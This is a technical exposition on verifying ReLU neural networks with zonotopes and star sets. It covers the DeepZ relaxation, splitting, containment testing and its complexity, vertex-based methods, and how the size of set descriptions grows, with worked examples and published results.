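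Let x be the neuron's input, with range [l, u] and l < 0 < u. DeepZ encloses the graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ. To find the best slope between 0 and 1, consider the gap max(0, x) − λx between the ReLU and the line y = λx. The gap is 0 at x = 0. It grows to λ|l| at the left end of the range and to (1 − λ)u at the right end. The upper line must therefore lie above the lower one by the larger of these two numbers. Raising λ increases λ|l| and reduces (1 − λ)u, so the larger one is smallest when they are equal, which gives

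λ = u/(u − l), with a vertical distance of |l|u/(u − l) between the lines.

Half of that distance is μ = −lu/(2(u − l)). The verifier replaces the neuron's output by

y = λx + μ + μβ, with β in [−1, 1].

Here β is a new, independent coefficient. To update the zonotope, the verifier multiplies row j of c and G by λ, adds μ to the centre's j-th entry, and appends one generator with μ in row j and zeros elsewhere. This takes time proportional to the number of generators. For every true pair of input and output, some β in [−1, 1] makes the equation hold, so the new zonotope contains every reachable point. Because y still depends on the old coefficients, the zonotope also preserves how this neuron varies with the others.

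The two lines and the vertical lines at x = l and x = u form a parallelogram. Its width is u − l, so its area is |l|u. The smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), drawn in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021). The triangle's area is |l|u/2, half that of the parallelogram.

Singh and colleagues proved that this slope gives the smallest area among parallelograms with two vertical sides. No zonotope has a smaller area, because a symmetric convex set that contains a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area. To derive this, call the triangle ABC and let A′, B′ and C′ be the mirror images of its corners.

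- If the centre of symmetry lies outside the triangle, the triangle and its mirror image can't overlap. A shared point and its image would both be in the triangle, and so would the centre, halfway between them. The set contains both triangles, so it has at least twice the area.
- If the centre lies inside, the corners and their images appear around it in the order A, C′, B, A′, C, B′. Joining neighbours to each other and to the centre gives six triangles that do not overlap. The one with corners A and C′ has the same area as the one with corners A and C, since C and C′ are equally far from the line through A and the centre. The six areas therefore add up to twice the area of ABC.

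So DeepZ's factor of two is the unavoidable price of symmetry for a single neuron.

### The relaxation on the running example

Both neurons have the range [−2, 2], so λ = ½ and μ = ½. With new coefficients β₁ and β₂, the outputs become

y₁ = ½(α₁ + α₂) + ½ + ½β₁
y₂ = ½(α₁ − α₂) + ½ + ½β₂.

This zonotope has centre (½, ½) and generators (½, ½), (½, −½), (½, 0) and (0, ½). It is an octagon with corners (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1). The area of a zonotope in the plane is four times the sum of |det(gᵢ, gⱼ)| over all pairs of generators. One pair contributes ½ and the other five contribute ¼ each, so the area is 4 × 1.75 = 7.

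The plain box [0, 2] × [0, 2], which takes each neuron's output range separately, makes a useful comparison.

| | Exact triangle | DeepZ octagon | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Smallest y₁ | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Largest y₁ + y₂ | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The octagon includes outputs down to −1, although ReLU outputs are never negative. Its area is also larger than the box's area of 4, which is the smallest possible for a zonotope containing this triangle. DeepZ minimises the area for each neuron separately, which doesn't minimise the size of the resulting set. Singh and colleagues mention minimising the volume of the whole zonotope instead, but consider this too computationally demanding. The octagon still gives a tighter bound on y₁ + y₂ than the box, because the box includes points where y₁ and y₂ are both large, which cannot happen.

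Neither enclosure contains the other, so a verifier gains by using both. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2025) describes PyRAT, a tool that always computes boxes alongside its zonotopes and intersects the resulting bounds. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) proves that if a known box excludes part of the zonotope before the ReLU, a verifier can compute an enclosure strictly inside DeepZ's.

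### How the error builds up

The spurious negative outputs can make a stable neuron in the next layer appear unstable. Suppose a neuron there has the input y₁ + y₂ + ½. The true range of this input is ½ to 2½, so the neuron is stable. Over the octagon, the range is −½ to 3½, so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable, relaxes it, and adds a generator that exact analysis would not need.

Errors also accumulate when the later layers do nothing at all. Take a neuron with input x in [−2, 2] and pass its output through further ReLUs, one per layer, with weight 1 and bias 0. Only the first ReLU has any effect, because its output is never negative. With DeepZ, however, the lower bound stays below 0 and the verifier relaxes the neuron again in every layer. Working through the formula gives the output after k layers as

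yₖ = (x + k + β₁ + … + βₖ)/(k + 1).

For x = 0 the true output is 0. The relaxation allows outputs from 0 to 1 after one layer, from 0 to 4/3 after two, and from 0 to about 1.71 after six. As k grows, the range approaches [0, 2] for every x. In that limit, the zonotope no longer relates the output to the input, so it is no better than a box.

Larger input sets make more neurons unstable, which increases the relaxation error. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on a digit-recognition network with 34,688 hidden neurons, trained to resist small changes to the image. For each of 100 images, they used DeepZ to try to prove that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most a given amount. The proof succeeded for 97% of the images with changes of up to 0.1, 79% with 0.2 and 37% with 0.3. The average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. Some proofs may have failed because the larger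 changes can actually alter the network's answer, and the percentages don't separate these cases from failures caused by relaxation error.

In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) hold that convex enclosures of any kind are often too loose for verification. They approximate each neuron with a quadratic function rather than a straight line, which produces curved, non-convex sets.

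### Splitting zonotopes along their generators

Despite these errors, zonotopes remain popular because every step is a matrix product or a sum. DeepZ took an average of 133 seconds per image on a network with 88,500 hidden neurons. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) still applies the same relaxation to each neuron. Exact star-set verifiers also use zonotopes as a prefilter.

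If the first enclosure is too loose, current verifiers divide the problem and try again. The simplest division relies on the fact that cutting a box parallel to a side leaves two smaller boxes. To split a zonotope along generator g, the verifier replaces g with g/2 and shifts the centre by +g/2 for one half and −g/2 for the other. Both halves are zonotopes, and their union is the original. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, split this way to check whether nearby inputs always receive the same classification when the network is confident about both. Earlier methods for this problem reached 15 ReLU neurons, and theirs handles networks with six layers of 50.

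Splitting the running example at α₁ = 0 raises the relaxation's lower bound on the output from −1 to −⅔. Athavale and colleagues' worked example has the same two neurons but inputs between 0 and 1, which is one quarter of the running example's input square. There z₁ is never negative, so only z₂ needs relaxing. The true range of y₁ + y₂ on that quarter is [0, 2], and DeepZ's formula gives [0, 2.5]. The published example gives [0, 3] because it uses 0.5 for μ where the formula gives 0.25. This range is looser but still a valid over-approximation.

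Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, reduce the number of splits by discarding inputs that the enclosure has shown to be safe. Suppose that outputs with y₁ + y₂ ≥ 2.5 are unsafe in the running example. The relaxation gives y₁ + y₂ = 1 + α₁ + ½β₁ + ½β₂, which can reach 2.5 only if α₁ ≥ ½, so the verifier keeps only the inputs with α₁ between ½ and 1 and runs the analysis again. Both neurons now range over [−½, 2], so λ = 0.8 and μ = 0.2. The maximum of y₁ + y₂ falls to 2.4, which proves the network safe without any split.

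In general, the condition on the inputs involves several coefficients at once, and Koller and colleagues enclose the remaining inputs in a smaller zonotope. This refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 4,402 to 1,529 on a set of sentence-classification networks. Their method uses only matrix operations, so it also runs well on graphics processors, which cut the longest verification time on those networks from 14.7 seconds to 1.5. However, using a graphics processor can weaken the guarantee. PyRAT, for example, accounts for rounding errors only when it runs on an ordinary processor.

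No number of splits along generators makes the running example exact. The first neuron switches on along the diagonal α₁ + α₂ = 0 of the input square. Some of the smaller boxes always straddle that line, and each of them produces negative outputs that the network cannot give. PyRAT and Koller and colleagues' verifier can also split at the neuron, along the diagonal. To do so, they must store the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 or its opposite with the set, which a plain zonotope cannot do.

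## How a star set records splits without enumerating vertices

A star set can store the inequality α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0, which a plain zonotope cannot. The star set's predicate holds any number of linear constraints on the coefficients α, so a verifier can split the set by rewriting the split as a constraint on α and adding it to the predicate.

### The cut rule

Suppose the verifier wants to keep the part of a star set where Hx ≤ g. Every point of the set has the form x = c + Gα, so the condition becomes H(c + Gα) ≤ g, which rearranges to

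(HG)α ≤ g − Hc.

The verifier adds these rows to the predicate and leaves c and G unchanged, as both Tran et al. and Bak et al. describe. The result is exact because, even when several choices of α give the same point x, either all of them satisfy the new rows or none does.

At a ReLU neuron, the rule needs no multiplication. The cut zⱼ ≤ 0 becomes Gⱼα ≤ −cⱼ, and the cut zⱼ ≥ 0 becomes −Gⱼα ≤ cⱼ, where Gⱼ is row j of G. The verifier only copies the p + 1 numbers in Gⱼ and cⱼ and changes some signs. On the side where the neuron is off, it then sets cⱼ and Gⱼ to zero without changing the predicate. It must add the cut first because the cut uses the values that this step erases.

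### The running example in star form

After the affine map, the running example has c = (0, 0), a matrix G with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a predicate with the four inequalities of the input square. Splitting at both neurons gives four pieces. Each piece still has c = (0, 0), and its predicate has the four old inequalities plus two new ones.

| Neurons 1 and 2 | Rows of G | Added to the predicate | Corners of the input region | Output set |
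|---|---|---|---|---|
| on, on | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0, −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) | triangle (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) |
| on, off | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | −α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, 1), (−1, 1) | segment (0, 0) to (2, 0) |
| off, on | (0, 0) and (1, −1) | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, −α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (1, −1), (−1, −1) | segment (0, 0) to (0, 2) |
| off, off | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | α₁ + α₂ ≤ 0, α₁ − α₂ ≤ 0 | (0, 0), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | the point (0, 0) |

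The last two columns are included only for checking, and the verifier does not compute them. The square's diagonals divide it into four triangles, which are the four input regions, so the regions cover every input. The first output set is the whole exact image, and the other three are two of its sides and one of its corners.

### Two records instead of one

An H-polytope is easy to cut with a half-space but can be hard to map through an affine layer, while a V-polytope is easy to map but can be hard to cut. A star set stores the inequalities on its input variables α separately from c and G, which define the affine function from α to the current layer. A cut changes only the inequalities, and an affine layer changes only c and G. The verifier never applies the function to the inequalities, which would require eliminating variables or enumerating vertices.

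The next layer shows how this works in practice. Suppose that it contains a neuron with input y₁ + y₂ − 1. Adding the two rows of G and subtracting 1 gives this input as a function of α, and the function differs from piece to piece:

- on, on: 2α₁ − 1
- on, off: α₁ + α₂ − 1
- off, on: α₁ − α₂ − 1
- off, off: −1

The verifier keeps the side where the neuron is on by adding α₁ ≥ ½ to the first predicate, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1 to the second and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 1 to the third. The fourth piece needs no split because the neuron's input is negative throughout. Even after a hundred layers, new constraints would still be inequalities in α₁ and α₂. Each predicate describes a region of the input square on which the network follows one affine formula, defined by c and G.

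### The same sets as polytopes

Every shape a star set can describe is a polytope, since an affine image of a polytope is always a polytope, but the star set's description can be far shorter. For the n-dimensional diamond, the set where |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1, an H-polytope needs 2ⁿ inequalities. A star set can describe it with 2n + 1 inequalities by adding variables t₁, …, tₙ. Its predicate is −tᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every i and t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ 1, and its matrix G selects the x variables. In 50 dimensions, the star set has 101 inequalities and the H-polytope has about 10¹⁵.

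Control theorists call the same object an AH-polytope. Sadraddini and Tedrake point out that it suits Minkowski sums, which arise when disturbances to a system accumulate over time. To add two AH-polytopes, a program adds the centres, puts the generators side by side and keeps both predicates. Intersecting two AH-polytopes takes more work. One way is to keep both groups of variables and add the equalities c₁ + G₁α = c₂ + G₂γ, which require the two descriptions to give the same point. A network verifier rarely needs to do this, because its unsafe set normally comes as a list of inequalities, which the cut rule handles.

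### Reading off the unsafe inputs

When an output piece meets the unsafe set U, the verifier can also find the inputs responsible. It intersects the piece with U, which adds rows to the predicate. The enlarged predicate describes exactly the α that lead to unsafe outputs. The verifier then combines this predicate with the centre and generators of the original input set, instead of those of the output, to get the corresponding inputs. Tran and colleagues prove that the union of these input sets over all pieces is the complete set of counterexamples.

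Suppose that outputs with y₁ ≥ 1.5 are unsafe in the running example. In the first two pieces, y₁ equals α₁ + α₂, so the new row is −α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1.5. In the other two, y₁ is always 0, so the new row is 0 ≤ −1.5, which no input satisfies. The unsafe inputs from the first piece form the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, ½) and (¾, ¾), and those from the second form its mirror image, with corners (1, 1), (½, 1) and (¾, ¾). Together the triangles cover one corner of the input square, 1/32 of its area.

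The unsafe outputs of the second piece form only a segment, from (1.5, 0) to (2, 0). The piece's G maps many inputs to each output, so the segment alone is not enough to recover the triangle of inputs that produces it. The star set still has that triangle because its inequalities are written in terms of the inputs.

Engineers can also use these regions to repair a network. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) compute the exact set of unsafe inputs, add examples from it to the training data, retrain the network and verify it again, repeating until it is safe. They repaired every unsafe network in their two test problems, a collision-avoidance controller and a rocket lander, with negligible loss of performance. Their verifier tracks vertices rather than using star sets.

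The unsafe inputs can be recovered exactly only if the reachability analysis is exact. Tran and colleagues also describe an approximate mode, which never splits. It instead gives each unstable neuron a new variable for its output and constrains the neuron's input and output to a triangle containing the ReLU's graph. Projecting these variables out of the final predicate leaves a region that contains every unsafe input but may also contain safe ones.

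### Facets, pictures and volumes

The star set's indirect description is a disadvantage when people need more from a reachable set than bounds and emptiness tests, as they often do. For example, listing the output set's facets still requires eliminating variables.

Plotting a star set is manageable because a picture has only two dimensions. To show two of 50 coordinates, a program takes the two corresponding rows of c and G. It then solves linear programs that maximise in different directions, each of which gives a point on the boundary. Between two neighbouring corners, it searches outwards from the line that joins them and either finds a new corner or confirms that the line is an edge. A picture with k corners takes about 2k linear programs.

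Exact volume is hard to compute in high dimensions, even for an H-polytope. If G is square and invertible, the volume of a star set is |det G| times the volume of its predicate. For the first piece of the running example, this gives 2 × 1 = 2. If G has more columns than rows, many α give the same point and the formula doesn't apply, so the program has to project first.

### Containment

In the running example, three of the four output sets lie inside the first. A verifier that detected this could discard those three before the next layer, since later layers depend only on y. The answer "safe" or "unsafe" would stay correct, although the verifier would lose some of the unsafe inputs, such as the triangle from the second piece. Containment tests are also useful across separate proofs. To show that no 2-by-2 patch of changed pixels alters the classification of a 28 by 28 image, a verifier must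 check 729 patch positions. In *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2022) stop such a proof early if the current set lies inside one already proved safe. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, 61% of the patch sets lay inside the set for small changes to all pixels after one layer, and 83% did after five.

The difficulty of testing whether one set contains another depends mainly on how the program stores the outer set. If the outer set is an H-polytope, the program maximises each inequality's left side over the inner set and compares the result with the right side. A star set has no such list of inequalities on its points. Freund and Orlin's *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* shows that testing whether a V-polytope contains an H-polytope is hard. This result carries over to star sets because a V-polytope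 is a star set whose generators are its corners and whose coefficients are non-negative and add up to 1. Testing equality is also hard because it includes containment in both directions.

Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear program for confirming containment works as follows. Let the inner set be c₁ + G₁α with C₁α ≤ d₁, and the outer set c₂ + G₂γ with C₂γ ≤ d₂. Containment means that every allowed α has an allowed γ that gives the same point. The test looks for one affine rule, γ = Γα + β, that provides a suitable γ for all α at once. The rule gives the same points if

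G₁ = G₂Γ and c₁ = c₂ + G₂β.

It respects the outer predicate if some matrix Λ without negative entries satisfies

ΛC₁ = C₂Γ and Λd₁ ≤ d₂ − C₂β,

because then C₂γ = ΛC₁α + C₂β ≤ Λd₁ + C₂β ≤ d₂. All the conditions are linear in the unknowns Γ, β and Λ. They are also linear in c₁ and G₁, so a control engineer can let the optimiser choose a controller whose reachable set passes the test.

If the columns of G₂ are linearly independent, each point of the outer set has only one γ, and the test is exact. The pieces of an ACAS Xu network satisfy this condition as long as no layer has mapped different inputs to the same point. If the columns are linearly dependent, every α may have a suitable γ even though no single affine rule gives them all.

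The test fails on the input square when the inner set is the square written as a box and the outer set is the same square written as weighted averages of its four corners. Each corner has only one choice of weights, 1 for itself and 0 for the others. An affine rule must then give the centre the weights (½, 0, ½, 0), because it is the midpoint of one diagonal, and also (0, ½, 0, ½), because it is the midpoint of the other. No rule can do both, so the test does not confirm that the square contains itself. It succeeds only once the inner square is shrunk to half its width. Sadraddini and Tedrake give a milder example, the Minkowski sum of a triangle and a narrow box, where the inner copy must shrink to 68% of its size.

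For zonotopes the test performs much better. The conditions on Λ reduce to requiring that, in each row of Γ, the absolute values of the entries and of the matching entry of β add up to at most 1. Sadraddini and Tedrake generated more than 10,000 random zonotopes in three to ten dimensions, with at most 12 generators each, and compared the largest scaling of the inner zonotope that actually fits with the largest that the test confirms. The two differed by less than 1% in nearly 98% of cases and never by more than 10%. The difference tended to grow slightly with the dimension, but they could not check much higher dimensions because finding the true answer meant listing corners. *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes* (Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff, 2024) later supported these findings with a proof of the test's precision.

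Sadraddini and Tedrake left open whether an exact test for zonotopes could avoid enumeration. Kulmburg and Althoff, in *On the co-NP-Completeness of the Zonotope Containment Problem*, proved that no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP. The problem is in co-NP because a negative answer is easy to check. Given a point of the inner zonotope, one linear program shows whether it lies outside the outer one. Their hardness proof needs only a cube as the inner set. An algorithm that finds the largest cube that fits in a zonotope around its centre could also compute how far a parallelotope (a skewed box) extends from its centre when distance is the sum of the absolute coordinates, which is a known NP-hard problem. Since cubes and zonotopes are star sets, containment between star sets is hard even when the inner set is a cube and the outer set is a zonotope.

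The hardness depends on the dimension. According to Kulmburg and Althoff, a zonotope with m generators in n dimensions has at most twice "m choose n − 1" facets. For a fixed n, this number is polynomial in m, so a program can list the facets and check each one. But even 20 generators in ten dimensions can produce 335,920 facets. Froese and colleagues show that, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any exact algorithm has a running time whose exponent grows in proportion to the dimension.

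Froese and colleagues also connect zonotope containment to neural networks. In a network with one hidden layer, no biases and a single output, a neuron with output weight a > 0 contributes a·max(0, w·x), which is the largest value of v·x for v on the segment from 0 to aw. The network's output is therefore the largest value of v·x over a zonotope Z⁺, built from the neurons with positive output weights, minus the largest value over a second zonotope Z⁻, built from the neurons with negative output weights. Some input gives a positive output exactly when Z⁺ extends further than Z⁻ in some direction, which means that Z⁺ does not lie inside Z⁻. A containment test for zonotopes would therefore answer a reachability question about this network.

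*Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems*, by Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff, describes faster partial methods: a guided search through the corners and two random methods that settle containment with a certain probability. A probable containment is not enough to discard a piece in an exact proof. Fischer and colleagues avoid the problem by enclosing the zonotopes they compare in boxes, so that each test takes only two comparisons per dimension. This test misses some true containments, but then the proof only takes longer, because the verifier finishes it in the usual way.

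### Tracking vertices and facets together

Three of the researchers behind the star-set method, Xiaodong Yang, Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson, also worked on an alternative that does store vertices. *Reachability analysis of deep ReLU neural networks using facet-vertex incidence* (Yang, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) represents each piece by the coordinates of its vertices and a matrix of zeros and ones. The matrix has a row for each facet and a column for each vertex, with a 1 wherever the facet contains the vertex. For a three-dimensional box, it has six rows and eight columns, with four 1s in every row.

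An affine map changes the coordinates but not the matrix. To find a neuron's range, the verifier takes the smallest and largest values of the coordinate zⱼ among the vertices, so it solves no linear program. Yang and colleagues consider this the main advantage because, they say, the linear programs in other methods usually have many variables. That criticism applies less to exact star sets on ACAS Xu, where the linear programs have only five variables, though a star-set verifier must solve a great many of them.

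The verifier needs the matrix to make cuts. A cut at zⱼ = 0 creates a new vertex wherever it crosses an edge, so the verifier has to know which pairs of vertices share an edge. It can work this out from the matrix, because an edge joins two vertices if no third vertex lies on all the facets they share. The verifier then computes the crossing point on each edge whose ends lie on opposite sides of the cut, deletes the vertices on the unwanted side, and adds a row to the matrix for the new facet.

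In the running example, the first cut leaves a triangle with vertices (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Their second coordinates are 0, 2 and −2, so the second neuron is unstable. The edge between (0, 2) and (0, −2) crosses z₂ = 0 halfway, at (0, 0). Its ends come from the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the new vertex comes from their midpoint, also (0, 0). The upper part has vertices (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0), matching the first row of the table. By keeping the input position of every vertex, the verifier can recover unsafe inputs here too.

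The published timings favour vertices on small inputs, but they do not isolate the effect of the representation. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) presents a forerunner of the method, which stores faces of every dimension, and reports that it is significantly more efficient than NNV, the tool with the original star-set implementation. But Bak and colleagues made star-set analysis more than 100 times faster than NNV by improving the surrounding algorithm, so a lead over NNV could come from the implementation as much as from the vertices. *Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks*, whose exact method also starts from a list of vertices, reports better results on ACAS Xu than earlier methods, particularly reachability methods.

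A prefilter also helps vertex methods. Yang and colleagues first enclose a set's outputs in a quickly computed over-approximation called a V-zono, then run the exact analysis only where the enclosure intersects the unsafe set. This made their verifier five times faster than exact analysis alone and halved its memory use. *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues, presents Veritex, a tool that includes the V-zono and both exact representations.

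A program can also combine the two approaches by keeping c and G and attaching a list of corners to the predicate. To bound zⱼ, it evaluates one row of G at every corner instead of solving a linear program, which takes five multiplications per corner on ACAS Xu. This helps only when there are few corners, which rules out images in which every pixel can vary.

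## How large each description becomes

The size of a description is how many numbers a program must store for it. Althoff and colleagues give the counts for polytopes and zonotopes. In a star set, each of the n rows of c and G takes p + 1 numbers, and so does each of the q inequalities in the predicate.

| Representation | Numbers stored | Diamond of the running example | Zonotope with n = 5, p = 20 |
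|---|---|---|---|
| H-polytope | m(n + 1) | 12 | 58,140 |
| V-polytope | rn | 8 | 50,360 |
| Zonotope | n(p + 1) | 6 | 105 |
| Star set | n(p + 1) + q(p + 1) | 18 | 945 |

The star set is the longest description of the diamond because it explicitly includes the limits −1 ≤ αᵢ ≤ 1, which every zonotope has by definition. For the five-dimensional set, both polytope descriptions are about 500 times as long as the zonotope description.

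### Facets and corners of a zonotope

The last column relies on two formulas that Kochdumper (2022), in *Extensions of Polynomial Zonotopes and their Application to Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, uses to compare representations. Suppose that a zonotope is in general position, meaning that any n of its generators are linearly independent, and that p is at least n. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the zonotope has

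A zonotope with p generators in n dimensions has at most 2·C(p, n − 1) facets and 2·[C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, n − 1)] corners.

The first formula comes from counting the directions a facet can face. On a facet, generators perpendicular to the direction the facet faces can have any coefficient in their range, while every other generator's coefficient must be at one end of its range. A facet has n − 1 dimensions, so exactly n − 1 generators are perpendicular to its direction. Each choice of n − 1 generators is perpendicular to two opposite directions, and so gives two facets.

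At a corner, every generator's coefficient is either 1 or −1. If the corner is the furthest point in direction v, the coefficient of generator g is 1 when g·v is positive and −1 when it is negative. The p hyperplanes g·v = 0 divide the space of directions into regions, one for each corner, and the second formula is the standard count of those regions.

A zonotope with n = 5 and p = 20 has 2 × 4,845 = 9,690 facets and 2 × (1 + 19 + 171 + 969 + 3,876) = 10,072 corners. A layer that maps a box of 20 inputs to five neurons produces such a zonotope. The box has 40 facets, so an H-polytope would grow from 40 inequalities to 9,690 in one affine map. A projection can also shorten the list of inequalities. If the same layer had a single neuron, the image would be an interval with two inequalities.

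Zonotopes lose this advantage when the set is not symmetric. One of Kochdumper's examples is the smallest convex set that contains the 20-dimensional cube [−1, 1]²⁰ and the point v = (2, 0, …, 0). It has 1,048,577 corners, so a V-polytope needs about 21 million numbers, but an H-polytope needs 77 inequalities, or 1,617 numbers. A star set can describe each point in the set as w + λv, where λ ≥ 0 and every wᵢ lies between −(1 − λ) and 1 − λ. This takes 21 variables and 41 inequalities, or 1,342 numbers, not many fewer than the H-polytope.

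### Growth through a network

In an ACAS Xu network, a star set at a layer of 50 neurons stores 50 × 6 = 300 numbers in c and G. Each inequality adds six numbers (five coefficients and a right-hand side), so the ten inequalities of the input box add 60. An exact split adds one inequality to each half and no variables. Even a star set that the verifier has split at all 300 neurons in the network has only 310 inequalities, so it stores 300 + 310 × 6 = 2,160 numbers, or about 17 kilobytes in double precision.

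An H-polytope in the same layer needs 51 numbers per inequality or equality because it describes the set in the layer's 50 coordinates. After the first affine map, it has ten inequalities and 45 equalities, which take 2,805 numbers before any cut. Its later growth is harder to predict. Each cut adds an inequality, but switching a neuron off projects the set, which can lengthen or shorten the list of constraints.

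Over-approximations grow differently because they add variables. The table shows how large the description can become by the end of the last hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network if all 300 neurons are unstable.

| Method | Added for each unstable neuron | Largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Exact star set | one inequality in each half | 2,160 numbers per piece |
| Zonotope with the DeepZ relaxation | one generator | 15,300 numbers |
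| Star set that never splits | one variable and three inequalities | 293,760 numbers |

Singh and colleagues attribute DeepZ's longer running times on larger input sets to the growing number of generators. The star set that never splits has up to 305 variables and 910 inequalities under Tran and colleagues' rule. Each unstable neuron adds both inequalities and a variable, so the predicate gains rows and columns, and the description grows with the square of the number of unstable neurons. About half of the predicate's entries are zeros, because an inequality cannot involve variables that later neurons introduce, and sparse storage can omit these zeros. A single exact piece is much smaller than either over-approximation, but each over-approximation needs only one set.

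Even exact pieces are large when the input is an image. If all 784 pixels of a digit can vary, c and G take 50 × 785 = 39,250 numbers in a 50-neuron layer, and each split adds 785 numbers instead of six. The 1,568 inequalities of the input box would take 1.2 million numbers if the program stored them in full, but it can store them as two lists of bounds. The description is much shorter when few pixels vary. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) tests attacks that darken only the brightest pixels of a digit. At the strictest threshold, an average of 15 pixels change, so an inequality takes about 16 numbers.

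The number of coordinates also becomes a problem for large image classifiers. The same paper reports experiments on VGG19, whose first layer outputs 224 × 224 × 64 values, about 3.2 million. If 100 neurons in that layer are unstable, an over-approximate star set gains 100 generators and takes about 2.4 gigabytes. In the experiments, the input varies only along the line between a photograph and an altered copy, so each star set in an exact analysis needs one generator and takes about 51 megabytes. A hundred unstable neurons can cut that line into 101 pieces, whose star sets would take 5.2 gigabytes together, but a verifier can process them one at a time.

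### Redundant constraints

A star set gains an inequality only when a neuron is unstable, so every new inequality removes part of the set. Later inequalities can make an earlier one redundant, meaning that the others already imply it. In the running example, the piece with both neurons on has six inequalities, but its input region is a triangle and needs only three. The bounds α₁ ≥ −1, α₂ ≤ 1 and α₂ ≥ −1 are redundant. Keeping them leaves the set unchanged but uses memory and makes every later linear program larger.

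To test whether an inequality is redundant, a program temporarily removes it and maximises its left side subject to the others. If the maximum does not exceed the right side, the inequality is redundant. The program has to delete redundant inequalities one at a time because, if two are identical, each is redundant while the other is present, and deleting both could enlarge the set. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the computation as very heavy when there are thousands of constraints.

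Some methods must identify redundant inequalities. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) presents an exact method that starts from one input and finds the region around it on which the network is affine. The method writes one inequality per neuron, including the stable ones, and then crosses each face of the region into the neighbouring region. Finding which inequalities correspond to faces can take one linear program per inequality. Enclosing the region in a box first can reduce this work, because any inequality that the whole box strictly satisfies is redundant. This check found up to 90% of the redundant inequalities.

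Most of the inequalities that these methods collect can become redundant. Fan, Huang and colleagues counted the faces of the regions that such inequalities define, in networks before and after training, in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Simple Polytopes* (2023). A region can have as many faces as the network has neurons, and they constructed networks in which even the average number of faces is high, but the ordinary networks they measured had far simpler regions. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average has a bound that depends on the input dimension and not on depth.

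With two inputs, repeatedly splitting a square produces pieces with at most four edges on average. A line that cuts a polygon with k edges crosses two of them. Each half keeps part of both crossed edges and gains the cut as a new edge, so the halves have k + 4 edges in total, or fewer if the line passes through a corner. After s cuts, the square has therefore become s + 1 pieces with at most 4(s + 1) edges in total. The stored descriptions keep growing, however, because each cut adds an inequality to both halves. When repeated splitting has produced 1,000 pieces, each has gone through an average of at least log₂ 1,000, or about ten, cuts. An average piece then has at least about 14 stored inequalities but needs at most four.

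### The number of pieces

An exact method needs a piece for every on-off pattern that some input produces, so N neurons can require up to 2ᴺ pieces. Tran and colleagues give this worst case for star sets, and Xiang and colleagues give it for H-polytopes.

For the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network, 2ᴺ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but having only five inputs lowers the limit. Within a five-dimensional region where the earlier layers are affine, the 50 neurons of a layer define at most 50 flat cuts, which produce at most C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 5) = 2,369,936 parts. Multiplying this bound over six layers gives about 1.8 × 10³⁸. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) states the general form of this bound.

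The actual number of sets is lower still. According to *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Nⁿ is a better estimate than 2ᴺ for a network with n inputs. For ACAS Xu, Nⁿ would be 2.4 × 10¹² over the whole input space, but a safety property covers only a small part of that space. Tran and colleagues obtained 421 star sets for one network and the inputs of property 3. Each star set in the output layer takes at most 1,890 numbers to store, so the entire exact reachable set fits in 6.4 megabytes.

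*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that the expected number of patterns in a network at initialisation is far below the maximum. In its experiments, the number stayed small throughout training, even on tasks where more patterns would have helped.

Larger input sets produce more pieces. On a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs and only 140 neurons, Tran and colleagues' exact method proved robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.0058, but ran out of memory on larger changes because it produced too many star sets. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* identifies the size of the input set as the most important factor in performance, and criticises the literature for concentrating on the size of the network.

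A verifier can save memory by storing the union as one object. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) uses hybrid zonotopes, which have some coefficients that can take only two values. The description grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. Exact reachability is NP-complete even with this shorter description, so a solver may still have to search through many combinations of the two-valued coefficients.

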